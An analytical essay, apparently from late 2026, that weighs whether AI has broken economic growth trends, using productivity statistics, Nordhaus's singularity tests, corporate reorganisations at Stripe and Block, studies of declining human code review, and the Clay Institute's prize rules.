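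The same pattern of errors is dangerous in driving. A car that chose correctly at 999 junctions out of 1,000 would soon crash, and it can't undo a wrong turn and try again. Robots that handle fragile objects and agents that send real payments have the same problem. Developers can let such systems practise in simulations, where mistakes do little harm, but the skill transfers only if the simulation is accurate enough. That may be why Yann LeCun can be right that cars still can't drive themselves everywhere, even in the same week that a model helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

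Models also do not keep learning after training, as Bostrom points out. A model working in Lean can still succeed on its next attempt without retaining anything from the last one. But in a job where each case is slightly different and nobody can automatically check the result, a worker who remembers last month's mistakes has an advantage even over a model that scores highly in mathematics.

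## Has economic growth broken its trend?

The Riemann proof will barely change any country's gross domestic product (GDP), which counts the goods and services that people, companies and governments pay for. To pass the growth test, AI would have to change that total. Statistical agencies publish new GDP estimates every quarter, so this test is the easiest of the four to check.

### How fast growth would have to be

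Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defines explosive growth as growth of more than 30 per cent a year in gross world product, the combined output of all countries. Output doubles in about 23 years at 3 per cent annual growth, but in under three years at 30 per cent. After 18 years of 30 per cent growth, the economy would be more than 100 times as large.

Economic growth has sped up greatly before. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) fitted two million years of estimated world output with three modes of exponential growth: hunting, farming and industry. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives Hanson's fitted doubling times as 224,000 years for hunting, 909 for farming and 6.3 for industry. Each later mode was more than 100 times as fast as the one before. If growth sped up by a similar factor again, output would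 double every 9 to 16 days.

Hanson says his data only "weakly" suggest such a change within a century. He had only two earlier transitions to work from, and the figures for prehistory rest largely on guesses about population. The 6.3-year doubling time is also a fitted value that the world economy has never reached. According to David Roodman's study for Open Philanthropy, output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019. From that pace, the same jump would make output double every four to seven weeks, still far beyond Davidson's threshold.

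Economists don't agree on what the existing trend is. Roodman found that the economy has, on average, doubled faster the bigger it has become, which would make the steady growth of recent generations the exception. Davidson attributes the earlier acceleration to a feedback between output and population, and the steady growth to the demographic transition, which ended that feedback. Income per person in the leading countries has since grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years. AI could restart the feedback if machines could do people's work, because an economy can build more machines as it gets richer.

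Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) argue in *Is Growth Additive?* that even constant percentage growth is too optimistic a baseline. They study total factor productivity, the part of output that extra labour and capital don't account for, and find that it tends to rise by similar amounts rather than similar percentages. A rise from 100 to 101 is 1 per cent growth, but a rise from 200 to 201 is only 0.5 per cent. On their view, a country that kept growing at 1 per cent would be growing faster than its trend. That would not be a singularity, and a growth threshold as high as 30 per cent excludes it.

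Forecasts of explosive growth vary widely. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites work by Erdil and Besiroglu, who estimate a 50 per cent chance of explosive growth by the end of this century. It also cites a model in which growth can exceed 30 per cent a year in 2045.

### What Nordhaus tested

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), Yale economist and Nobel laureate William Nordhaus looked for signs that should appear before growth became so fast. He published the final version in 2021.

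He starts from the premise that an economy can't run on information alone, since people also need food, energy and materials. Cheaper computing therefore speeds up growth only if information capital, such as computers and software, can easily replace labour and other ordinary inputs. If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, companies shift so much work to computing as it gets cheaper that its share of their costs rises. Information capital then helps produce more information capital, and growth accelerates. If the elasticity is below 1, computing's share of costs falls as it gets cheaper, and further improvements eventually add little to growth.

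Nordhaus illustrates the difference with aircraft. Flying a plane with one pilot instead of two doubles output per pilot, while flying it with none removes the limit on output per pilot.

In Nordhaus's simulation, the labour force stays constant, capital becomes 10 per cent more productive every year, and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. By year 80, wages are rising by 200 per cent a year, because total income grows faster than workers' share of it shrinks. Growth crosses 20 per cent a year, his threshold for a singularity, when capital's share of income passes about 80 per cent.

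He then applied six tests to American data, mostly up to 2014 or 2015. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab has since rerun three of them.

| Expected sign of a singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's result, 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous; the elasticity is close to 1 | Not rerun, because consistent estimates are hard to maintain |
| Productivity growth rises | No | No break from recent levels |
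| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, but it reaches 80 per cent only around 2100 | Yes, on its existing trend |
| The capital stock grows ever faster relative to output | No | Not rerun, because the ratio could also fall |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Yes, but more than a century from dominance | Yes; one strong and two mild signs |
| Official statistics miss a growing part of productivity | No | Not rerun, for lack of regularly updated estimates |

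Nordhaus got the date of about 2100 by assuming that capital's share would keep rising by 0.47 percentage points a year. In the third quarter of 2026, workers received 53.0 per cent of the output of American businesses outside farming, leaving 47 per cent for capital. At Nordhaus's rate, capital would reach 80 per cent in about 2096, so his date has barely changed after a decade of rapid AI progress. But a straight-line projection would miss a sudden change, so this is better evidence about the present than about the 2030s.

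He also tested whether consumers might produce a boom by spending more on whatever technology makes cheap. Across 89 categories of American spending since 1929, he found that goods whose prices fell fastest took a slightly smaller share of budgets. This slowed growth by only about 0.1 per cent a year, but it suggests that if AI made software almost free, people might spend the savings on things like housing and care, where productivity rises slowly.

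The tests depend on one model of how a singularity would happen. Hanson notes in his blog post *Failed Singularity Model* that growth accelerates in Nordhaus's simulation even though the rate of innovation never changes. In the self-improvement loop, however, AI itself raises the rate of innovation, and the loop could run inside a few companies for some time before capital replaced much labour elsewhere. A commenter on the forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* also objected that Nordhaus used a fairly short run of data and made strong assumptions about what technological change would look like.

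### Twelve indicators

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* supplements the three surviving tests with measures such as interest rates and electricity generation. The July update rated two of its 12 indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild evidence and six as neutral. Output, labour productivity and total factor productivity were among the neutral indicators. The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation".

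To rate an indicator, the researchers estimate how much it normally varies and simulate what it would have done if it had stayed around its 2010 level. A value above 95 per cent of the simulations counts as strong evidence, and one between the 80th and 95th percentiles counts as mild. If nothing had changed since 2010, about 0.6 of the 12 indicators should show strong evidence by chance, and 1.8 should show mild evidence. The actual counts are well above these.

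However, this method also counts old trends as evidence. The strong ratings went to capital's share of income and to software and research as a share of business assets, both of which the lab describes as continuing their historical rise. They show that a long shift towards capital, which Nordhaus found years before ChatGPT's release, has persisted.

Another indicator is closer to a physical version of Good's loop. It measures the share of each dollar spent on electronics that goes to owners of capital rather than workers, across the whole supply chain. If that share reached 100 per cent, machines could in effect build more machines without human labour, but it is flat or falling slightly.

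The lab rated real interest rates as neutral in an earlier version of the tracker and as mild in the July update. In theory, people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so lenders can demand higher rates. But government borrowing can also push rates up, and a single change of category is weak evidence.

### The latest official figures

American statistics are the natural place to look first, since most of the leading AI companies are there.

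| Measure | Latest figure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GDP after inflation, third quarter of 2026 | Up 4.3 per cent (annual rate) | 2.2 per cent in the second quarter |
| Output per hour, third quarter of 2026 | Up 2.1 per cent on a year earlier | 2.2 per cent a year since late 2019; 1.5 per cent from 2007 to 2019 |
| Hours worked, third quarter of 2026 | Up 0.1 per cent (annual rate) | Output up 3.7 per cent |
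| Labour's share of output, third quarter of 2026 | 53.0 per cent | Lowest since records began in 1947 |
| Job openings, September 2026 | 7.5 million | 7.2 million in August |
| Businesses using AI, 21 September to 4 October 2026 | 24.6 per cent | 17.3 per cent in November 2025 |

The GDP figure comes from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), published on 25 November. A month earlier, the Bureau had estimated growth at 3.4 per cent. The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) attributes the revision largely to new data on software prices. The Bureau will publish a third estimate on 23 December.

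Growth of 4.3 per cent is fast for the United States, but output would take over 16 years to double at that rate, and the economy grew by more than 4 per cent in every year from 1997 to 2000. Much of the recent acceleration came from investment, and building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not the AI it runs makes anyone more productive.

Productivity is therefore a better guide. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives a preliminary annual rate of 3.6 per cent for the quarter, but quarterly figures are volatile, and the increase over the full year was 2.1 per cent. Since late 2019, productivity has grown 0.7 percentage points a year faster than in the previous business cycle. If that continued for ten years, workers would produce about 7 per cent more per hour than at the old pace. That would be very valuable, but productivity growth would only be back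 to about its average since the Second World War.

Even this modest improvement might not come from AI. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the years up to 2025 with 2013–2019. Output grew at nearly the same pace in both periods, but labour input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly in the later one. New technology could explain that, but so could companies shedding surplus staff they had kept through a downturn. Capital input also grew more slowly, which is hard to reconcile with a large wave of automation, since automation normally requires more machines and software.

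Employment has not collapsed. In September, employers hired 5.4 million people and lost 5.3 million, and layoffs hardly changed. But job growth had already been very weak. Fortune (2026) reported in February that officials had cut their estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, compared with 1.46 million in 2024. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson took the revision as a sign that an AI "productivity take-off" was finally visible, because the economy had kept growing with so few extra workers. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, saw no sign of AI in employment, productivity or inflation. Five months later, the Stanford lab that Brynjolfsson directs still rated productivity as neutral.

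### Many users, few hours

Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which charts data from a Census Bureau survey, shows that the share of American businesses using AI rose by more than 7 percentage points in about 11 months. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) calculates that an average of 40.7 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI over six recent surveys, compared with 23.8 per cent of firms with 20 to 49.

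Comparisons over longer periods are unreliable because the Bureau has changed its question. Until late 2025, it asked only about AI used to produce goods or services. It then asked about AI used in any business function, so part of the apparent jump from earlier years came from the change in wording. It has since reworded the question again.

A firm counts as a user even if only one employee occasionally drafts emails with a chatbot. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that people used generative AI in 5.7 per cent of working hours in mid-2025, up from 4.1 per cent in late 2024. If AI doubled productivity in those hours, output per hour across the economy would be only about 5.7 per cent higher than without AI, and that gain would be spread over several years. The share has probably risen since, but it would have to rise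 much further before even doubled productivity in those hours could produce explosive growth.

Executives don't expect a break in the trend soon. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives. Nine in ten said they had seen no effect from AI on productivity or employment over the past three years, and on average they predicted that it would raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three.

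### More code, but not many more releases

Software should be one of the first industries to show a break in trend, because coding agents are widely used and unusually good. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports Demirer, Musolff and Yang's finding that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, without a corresponding rise in downloads.

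At the top of that range, developers do 2.8 times as much coding for 1.3 times as many releases, so each release takes more than twice as much coding as before. Some of the extra code may improve products, and some may be experiments that nobody ships or code that takes longer to review and repair. People still have to decide what to build, test it and persuade customers to use it. If those steps take as long as before, they limit how much faster the whole process can get, just as slow tasks limit a partly automated laboratory.

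The missing downloads suggest another limit, which is that customers have limited time and attention for new software. Downloads are an imperfect measure of value, because an improved program can be worth more to the same number of users. But GDP won't rise much unless customers pay for the improvement or use it to produce more. A company that reports three times as much code has shown an increase in an input. It would need figures for sales or cost savings to show an effect on the economy.

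### Young workers and one-person firms

Averages can hide changes in small groups. An August 2026 update to the "Canaries" study by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The original study, which used payroll records from the company ADP, had put the relative decline at 13 per cent a year earlier. Junior programmers and customer-service agents do many of the well-defined tasks that AI handles best, while older colleagues rely more on unwritten experience.

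The title of the update begins "No Widespread Displacement", and the gap is consistent with the steady national figures because the affected group is small. The gap is also a comparison between groups, and higher interest rates and the end of the technology industry's hiring boom hit some of the same occupations, so it is hard to separate their effects from AI's. Even if AI explains the whole gap, a company that stops hiring juniors may be cutting costs without producing more, so the finding is stronger evidence about who loses work than about growth.

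Kahn cites a Nasdaq Economic Institute analysis of Census data that found a 20 per cent rise in one-person firms since 2025, while the formation of larger ones stayed roughly flat. The institute credits AI agents, which let an owner handle tasks such as bookkeeping and marketing without hiring anyone. That is plausible, but the period also followed a year of very weak job growth, and more people may have started businesses because they couldn't find jobs. The new firms should earn more than one-person firms used to at the same age if agents are the cause, but the firms should earn the same or less if the cause is a lack of jobs.

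### No break, or a delay?

This evidence could mean that AI is an ordinary useful technology and the growth trend will continue. It could also mean that AI's effects are real but delayed, or that the statistics miss them.

People would notice explosive growth in their homes and shops even if official statistics missed it. If output rose by 30 per cent a year while officials recorded 4 per cent, actual output would be nearly twice the official figure after three years. Errors of a percentage point are much more plausible, as the software price revision showed, and an extra percentage point of growth a year matters a great deal for living standards.

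Nordhaus also looked for hidden growth. If a bank uses an AI service that has improved far more than its recorded price suggests, the bank will serve more customers with the same measured input, so the missing improvement will show up in the bank's own productivity. Nordhaus checked industries outside information technology up to 2014 and found no broad acceleration. Researchers could repeat this test with current data, but it would miss improvements in things people use directly, such as a free chatbot that gives better medical advice.

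A delay is more plausible. In Brynjolfsson's "J-curve", companies first spend heavily on retraining staff, redesigning work and adapting software. National accounts don't include much of this in output, so measured productivity stagnates or dips before it rises. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption for similar reasons, though they don't expect a singularity to follow. Slok's answer to the J-curve was "Maybe not", and his doubt is reasonable because flat productivity figures are consistent with both the early part of the curve and a technology that will never raise productivity much.

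The theory makes testable predictions. Companies that adopted AI early should pass the dip first, so within a few years their productivity should be growing faster than that of similar companies. The gains should be largest in the industries where people use AI for the most hours, and spending on training and reorganisation should rise before the gains appear. If AI use reached, say, a quarter of all working hours and productivity in those industries still grew at its old rate, delay would no longer be a good explanation.

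The Census Bureau could help by linking its survey answers to the same firms' later sales and payrolls. Simply comparing AI users with non-users would be misleading, because Yotzov and colleagues found that more productive firms were already more likely to use AI. Researchers would need to compare each firm's growth before and after it adopted AI, and to distinguish firms that reorganised their work from those that only bought subscriptions.

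## Why some companies treat their old way of working as obsolete

Some companies have changed course without waiting for national statistics to show a break in growth. Stripe, which processes payments for more than 5 million businesses, told investors in a letter of 19 August, "We decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity," and said it had operated on that basis ever since (Stripe, 2026). Its chief executive, Patrick Collison, had opened a conference on 29 April by calling the date "day 119 of the singularity", according to The Blaze's *This company just bet billions on the singularity happening this year* (2026).

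### What Stripe means by the word

Collison and his co-signatories admit that the term is fuzzy. They use it to mean a large inflection in long-run trends, such as a huge increase in the rate at which people start companies. This is a version of the growth test applied to new firms instead of the whole economy, and it doesn't require a machine that improves itself or exceeds people. They also invite investors to imagine a world economy of a quadrillion dollars, nearly ten times its present size, but they give no date. At 3 per cent annual growth, world output would increase tenfold in 78 years without any singularity.

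Critics disliked the word "singularity". MBI Deep Dives' *Stripe’s “Singularity” and the Divergence from Adyen*, an investor's commentary, argues that anyone invoking a singularity should first be able to point to real economic growth of at least 5 per cent. ftav, in *The silicon god delusion*, complained of "wooly notions stated with axiomatic certainty". Both complaints are fair, but Stripe's managers may have been right to act on the change even if they chose a bad name for it.

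Stripe has acted on that basis mostly by selling different things. It has built services that let AI agents find suppliers, register with them and pay them. It has expanded in stablecoins, digital currencies whose value follows that of ordinary money, because it expects agents to use them. It also agreed to buy OpenRouter, which sends developers' requests to whichever AI model suits the task. The Blaze cites press reports that the price was just over $8 billion. Stripe thinks a private company can change direction more easily while the world is hard to predict, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) infers that any stock market listing is on indefinite hold. The letter does not describe how Stripe's own staff divide their work or make decisions, so it documents a new strategy but not a new kind of organisation.

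### Other explanations for Stripe's figures

Stripe gave Kahn three figures to support its date. Since January, incorporations through Atlas, its service for forming companies in Delaware, had more than doubled. New sign-ups to Stripe had risen 50 per cent in a year, the biggest jump it had seen. The median new customer in 2026 was earning 50 per cent more than the median new customer in 2025 had at the same stage.

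The last two figures are more persuasive together than separately. If Stripe had merely attracted many hobby projects, the typical newcomer would probably have earned less than before. The revenue figure is also a median, so a few very successful AI start-ups cannot have produced it.

The figures give much less support to the date. SaaStr, a site for software founders, pointed to similar numbers in Stripe's previous annual letter. New customers in 2025 were growing about 50 per cent faster than those from 2024, and Atlas incorporations had risen 41 per cent. The two measures of new customers are not identical, but the improvement seems to have been about as large before 1 January as after it. Stripe Economics' *The Age of the Solopreneur*, from the company's research newsletter, dates the renewed rise in American business applications to late 2024. Of the three figures, only the Atlas figure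 shows a clear acceleration.

Some of that acceleration probably came from Atlas winning customers from other ways of forming a company. Marginal Revolution's *More firms more dynamism* (2026) cites a count of 2.9 million new American businesses in the first five months of 2026, the strongest start to a year on record, but the title of PYMNTS's *Business Applications Jump 24% as AI Lowers Startup Costs* puts the national increase at 24 per cent. If Atlas doubled while national applications rose by that much, its share of them grew by about 60 per cent.

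Stripe acknowledges "selection effects", since innovative businesses are more likely to choose it. Comparison with Adyen, a European rival, suggests that these effects are large. Stripe's net revenue rose 41 per cent in the first half of 2026, while Adyen's rose 21 per cent. MBI Deep Dives points out that Adyen depends on large, established sellers, whereas Stripe handles payments for much of the AI industry, so its revenue grows as soon as that industry's sales do. Stripe has also bought several companies, which may have added to its growth. The gap looks like the result of a boom among start-ups, especially AI start-ups, with little sign of a similar boom in business as a whole.

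AI may still have caused that boom. According to PYMNTS, analysts at Citadel argue that AI lowers the size at which it makes sense for a business to hire a specialist, because the owner can use software for the work until then. Part of their evidence is weak. The median number of employees at very young start-ups fell from five to four in early 2023, one quarter after ChatGPT appeared, which seems too soon for a chatbot to have changed hiring much. The analysts note that interest rates were rising and hiring was slowing at the same time.

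### Why companies have layers and plans

A new firm can organise itself around AI from the start. An older firm already has managers, annual plans and several stages of review, and it needs to know what each was for before it can sensibly decide which to drop.

The old way of working mostly protected scarce programming time. Suppose a new feature takes 400 hours of programming. A company with few programmers can build only some of the features its staff propose, so managers might reasonably spend 20 hours choosing among them. They plan months ahead because the programmers are busy until then, and they review designs early because a mistake found late would waste expensive labour. But if an agent can build a rough version with four hours of human attention, the 20-hour discussion takes five times as much human time as trying the idea.

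A rough version can't show whether the feature is legal or secure, or whether the company will want to maintain it for ten years. People have to judge that and check the agent's work, and someone needs the authority to accept the risk. Agents make this judgment, checking, and authority scarcer because they produce far more proposals for the same few people to consider.

*The Nature of the Firm* (1937), by the economist Ronald Coase, gives the classic explanation of why companies exist. People could buy every task on the market, but each time they would have to find a supplier, agree a price and write a contract. An employer avoids much of this cost by hiring people and telling them what to do. Management has costs too, and they rise as the firm grows, so a firm should expand until organising one more task internally costs as much as buying it from outside.

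AI could reduce both costs, so Coase's theory does not predict whether companies will shrink or grow. If agents make it easier to find and pay suppliers, a small firm can buy services that once required employees, but if they make it easier to coordinate staff, a large firm can grow without slowing down. Stripe is betting on easier buying and selling between firms with its services for agents, while Block, the payments company that owns Cash App and Square, is betting on easier coordination within a firm.

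### Block's attempt to do without middle managers

In late February 2026, Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, cut about 4,000 jobs, roughly 40 per cent of its staff. Weeks later, he and Roelof Botha of the investment firm Sequoia published an essay forecasting the end of middle management (Munis, 2026). Neither man is a neutral observer, because Dorsey had layoffs to justify, and Sequoia invests in start-ups and considers speed the best predictor of their success.

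Dorsey and Botha, in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, treat hierarchy as a way to route information. They write that a leader can manage only three to eight people well, so the Roman army grouped its soldiers into eights, eighties and so on up to a legion of about 5,000. American railways copied military organisation in the mid-19th century, when lines had grown too long for informal management and trains were colliding. Each layer collects information from below and passes orders down, so adding layers slows decisions.

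Suppose a company has 4,096 workers and eight people under each manager. It needs 585 managers in four layers. If a question takes a day to cross each layer, an answer from the top takes eight days, four up and four back down. If AI summaries let each manager handle 16 people, the company needs only 273 managers in three layers, and the answer takes six days. That cuts the number of managers by more than half but the wait by only a quarter. To get much faster, the company has to let workers make decisions without asking.

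Dorsey and Botha want Block to do exactly that. Its staff work remotely, so their decisions, designs and code already exist as records. AI would turn these records into a constantly updated "world model" of the company, which workers could consult about priorities or delays instead of asking a manager. Block would keep three roles:

- specialists, who build and run the systems;
- "directly responsible individuals", who might own a problem such as the loss of one type of merchant for 90 days and take people from several teams to solve it;
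- player-coaches, who train colleagues while doing technical work themselves.

Dorsey and Botha acknowledge that similar experiments went badly. Spotify moved back towards conventional management as it grew, Zappos lost many employees after it abolished managers' titles, and the games company Valve struggled to extend its flat structure beyond a few hundred people. They think these companies lacked a technology that could coordinate the work.

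But perhaps hierarchies survived because managers do more than relay information. If two responsible individuals want the same lending engineers in the same month, an accurate world model can show them the conflict, but it doesn't give either of them the authority to settle it. In Coase's account, the employer would settle it with an instruction. Dorsey and Botha write only that the new structure will handle priorities and that people will still make ethical and high-stakes decisions. They don't explain who decides when two people of equal standing disagree.

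Block's early results look good. In Block's *Form 8-K* (2026), a regulatory filing from May, Dorsey wrote that by mid-April each engineer was making over 2.5 times as many changes to live software as in January. In the first half of April, AI tools reviewed more than 90 per cent of proposed changes. One tool, Builderbot, was making 15 per cent of changes almost alone, with a person deciding only whether to release them. The rate of incidents after a change had fallen by over 70 per cent from a year earlier and by over 40 per cent from the previous quarter.

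Together, the two incident figures imply that the rate had already halved by the end of 2025, before Dorsey cut the staff. The rise in changes per engineer may also be partly due to which engineers he kept. These figures come from the company's own letter, which was meant to reassure shareholders.

Block's profits are hard to interpret as well. Fortune (2026) reported in March that, if the company met its targets, gross profit per employee would double to about $2 million in 2026. With 40 per cent fewer employees, the figure would rise by two-thirds even if gross profit did not grow. By November, Block expected gross profit to grow 22 per cent that year, according to CNA's *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (2026). Banking and lending had helped Cash App grow, but Block's losses on loans and other money owed to it had also risen 65.6 per cent in a year. Its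 chief operating officer expected the first revenue directly from AI tools only in the fourth quarter. So far, Block has kept growing for about eight months with far fewer people, but it has not shown that AI made this possible.

Some people who know Block doubt that AI was the reason for its layoffs. Gizmodo's *The curious case of the Block AI layoffs* quotes Aaron Zamost, Jack Dorsey's head of communications until 2020, who thinks the cuts were more about proving Dorsey's "A.I. credentials". He notes that they included policy and diversity staff, whose jobs have little to do with coding agents. Current and former employees told reporters that AI can't replace the colleagues who left, according to HCAMag's *Inside Block's major lay-off*. Bloomberg's *Dorsey's 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026) describes a wider suspicion that companies use AI to make ordinary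 cost-cutting look visionary. Block's chief financial officer, Amrita Ahuja, told Fortune that she did not think the cuts were about bloat.

### A company that doubled its output of code

Better evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before someone merges it into the product. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, which he would measure by counting merged pull requests. The researchers agreed not to name the firm.

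| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share of pull requests that a person reviewed | 89 per cent | 68 per cent |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39 per cent | 21 per cent |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19 per cent | 84 per cent |
| Monthly spending on Claude Code per developer | $42 | $856 |

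The company reached its target in the tenth month. The order itself had little effect. Developers produced about 12 per cent more when they started using AI, and the gain kept growing as they used it more. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption with that of developers whose AI use did not change in the same months. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by about 1.5 and that company-wide changes account for the rest of the doubling. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only 14 and 18 per cent, neither clearly distinguishable from zero, though He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

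The engineers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, although a target like this gives people a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the increase, and nobody measured whether the extra code was worth having.

The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by handing review to AI. The falling percentages in the table understate this change because the total was growing. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, 11 had no human review. By April, the company produced 310 in the same length of time, and about 99 of them had no human review, roughly nine times as many as before.

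That does not seem to have caused a sudden drop in quality. Developers withdrew no larger a share of changes than before and did not have to fix AI-written changes unusually often. But these measures only cover problems that someone notices soon, so they would miss a security hole that nobody exploits for a year, or a gradual loss of staff who understand the code.

The findings of He and colleagues fit the argument about scarce work well. When drafting became easy, checking became the bottleneck, and the company had to either wait for reviewers or change what counted as review. The findings may not generalise to other companies, because this firm gave its developers as much AI as they wanted and much of its code was new. Adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in code collections started since 2022 but by only 12 per cent in older ones, which could be chance. A bank that runs on software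 from the 1990s would probably gain less.

People are also reviewing less code elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no trace of AI, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of those that did. That gap disappears when the analysis gives each contributor proper weight, so it comes from a small number of very active people. For one such group, which the study calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50 per cent before coding agents existed to below 30 per cent. Even before the agents, this group worked with less oversight than their colleagues.

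*On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, finds that most changes made jointly by people and AI are closed without explicit review. Contributors with little responsibility for the code get such changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members do. A sensible organisation would presumably give these contributors more scrutiny, since they are less likely to know what else their changes might break.

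### When reorganising makes sense without a singularity

A company can have good reason to change its routines whatever its managers think about the singularity. Suppose a change to a product takes 20 working days, 10 for programming and 10 for approval and review. Halving the time for approval and review cuts the total by 25 per cent. If agents reduce programming to two days, the change takes 12 days, and the same halving cuts the total by 42 per cent. Redesigning approvals is then much more valuable, even if AI never improves again.

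Companies that add agents to an unchanged process may therefore miss much of the benefit. Josh Bersin's *Is Block’s Decision To Layoff 40% of Its Workforce A Bellwether* (2026) describes a study of more than 70 companies. Most of those that treated AI as a tool for individual productivity did not reduce their staff much. Bersin, a human resources consultant, concludes that a company must re-engineer its work to make cuts like Block's. He sells advice on such redesigns, so he has a financial interest in that conclusion. It is plausible, but the study alone can't establish it, because companies that redesign their work may have meant to cut staff anyway.

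Expectations about future AI matter more for steps that are hard to undo. A manager who drops the second signature on low-risk changes, or plans by the quarter instead of the year, can reverse the decision within weeks. Dismissing thousands of people is harder to reverse because they take unwritten knowledge with them. Tech Jacks Solutions cites a Careerminds survey of about 600 human resources professionals in which roughly half of the leaders said they had rehired for eliminated roles within six months. A third had lost critical skills after layoffs that they attributed to AI. The survey is only rough evidence, but it suggests that many companies cut jobs because of what they hoped AI would do.

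Stripe's bets also vary in how much they depend on its date. Its tools for billing AI use will earn money even if AI turns out to be an ordinary growing industry. OpenRouter is a riskier bet. Its token volume grew by 9 per cent a week this year, or about 17-fold between January and the letter in August. It would presumably have to grow much more to justify a price above $8 billion, and Stripe would have overpaid if customers settled on a few models and bought directly from the companies that make them.

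Waiting is risky too. The firm in He and colleagues' study needed ten months to double its output despite generous budgets, so a competitor that starts a year late can't catch up in a few weeks. But it can copy the methods that worked and skip the ones that failed.

Using agents to draft code could also leave companies short of people who can check it. Programmers learn to judge code partly by writing it and having colleagues correct them, so a company that stops hiring juniors may have too few good reviewers in ten years. The shortage won't matter if agents can reliably review their own work by then, but otherwise it will be slow to fix.

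He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and decide in advance which changes can go ahead without a person. They also advise companies to keep a record of which code people no longer review. The record would take little effort to maintain, and if the agents proved less reliable than expected, engineers would know where to start looking for mistakes.

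## How science and government are revising rules made for human speed

A company can leave some of its code unread if its managers accept the risk. Journals, courts and regulators are less free to skip review because other people rely on it. Their experts' time was always limited, and they coped partly because each submission took its author a lot of effort. The Business Times' *Forget six fingers. AI’s bigger story is quantity*, a column by a Singapore investor, describes that effort as a filter that AI is now removing.

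Suppose a paper takes 300 hours to write and publication is worth 600 hours of work to its author. Writing it is worthwhile only if the chance of acceptance is at least 50 per cent. If AI cuts the writing to six hours, a 1 per cent chance is enough. The journal receives far more papers of lower average quality, even if no author has become less able or less honest, and each still takes reviewers as long to read. Judges and officials face the same problem when AI cuts the time needed to write a lawsuit or public comment from days to minutes.

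Better AI would not necessarily help. The column gives the example of curl, a small program that countless devices use. Its maintainers stopped paying for reports of security flaws after receiving too many poor AI submissions. AI-assisted reports are now largely accurate, but there are still too many of them, and accurate reports create more work because maintainers have to fix the flaws instead of discarding the reports.

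### The Clay Mathematics Institute's million dollars

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to each of seven problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. It avoids a flood of submissions by accepting none directly and leaving journals and other mathematicians to do the first sorting. But Levent Alpöge's computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he found with Claude, has put the institute in a difficult position. "The rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era," its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026).

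The rules in question, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules*, date from September 2018 and do not mention computers.

| Condition | How the rules define it | The Riemann proof on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Normally in a refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute, with named editors and expert referees | Public code and draft explanations, but no complete account in a journal |
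| Waiting time | At least two years after that publication | Not yet started |
| General acceptance | The Institute's judgement, based on articles, conferences, awards and other signs of consensus | Strong confidence that the theorem is true, but little understanding of why |
| Detailed examination | A committee of at least three people, at least two of them experts in the area | Not yet due |

The two-year wait starts at publication, not the announcement. If a journal published a complete proof this month, the Institute could not award the prize before December 2028. Bridson's latest statement is "We haven't decided", and the current rules postpone that decision for at least two years. The Institute could change the rules at any time, but its page *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* still gives the 2018 version.

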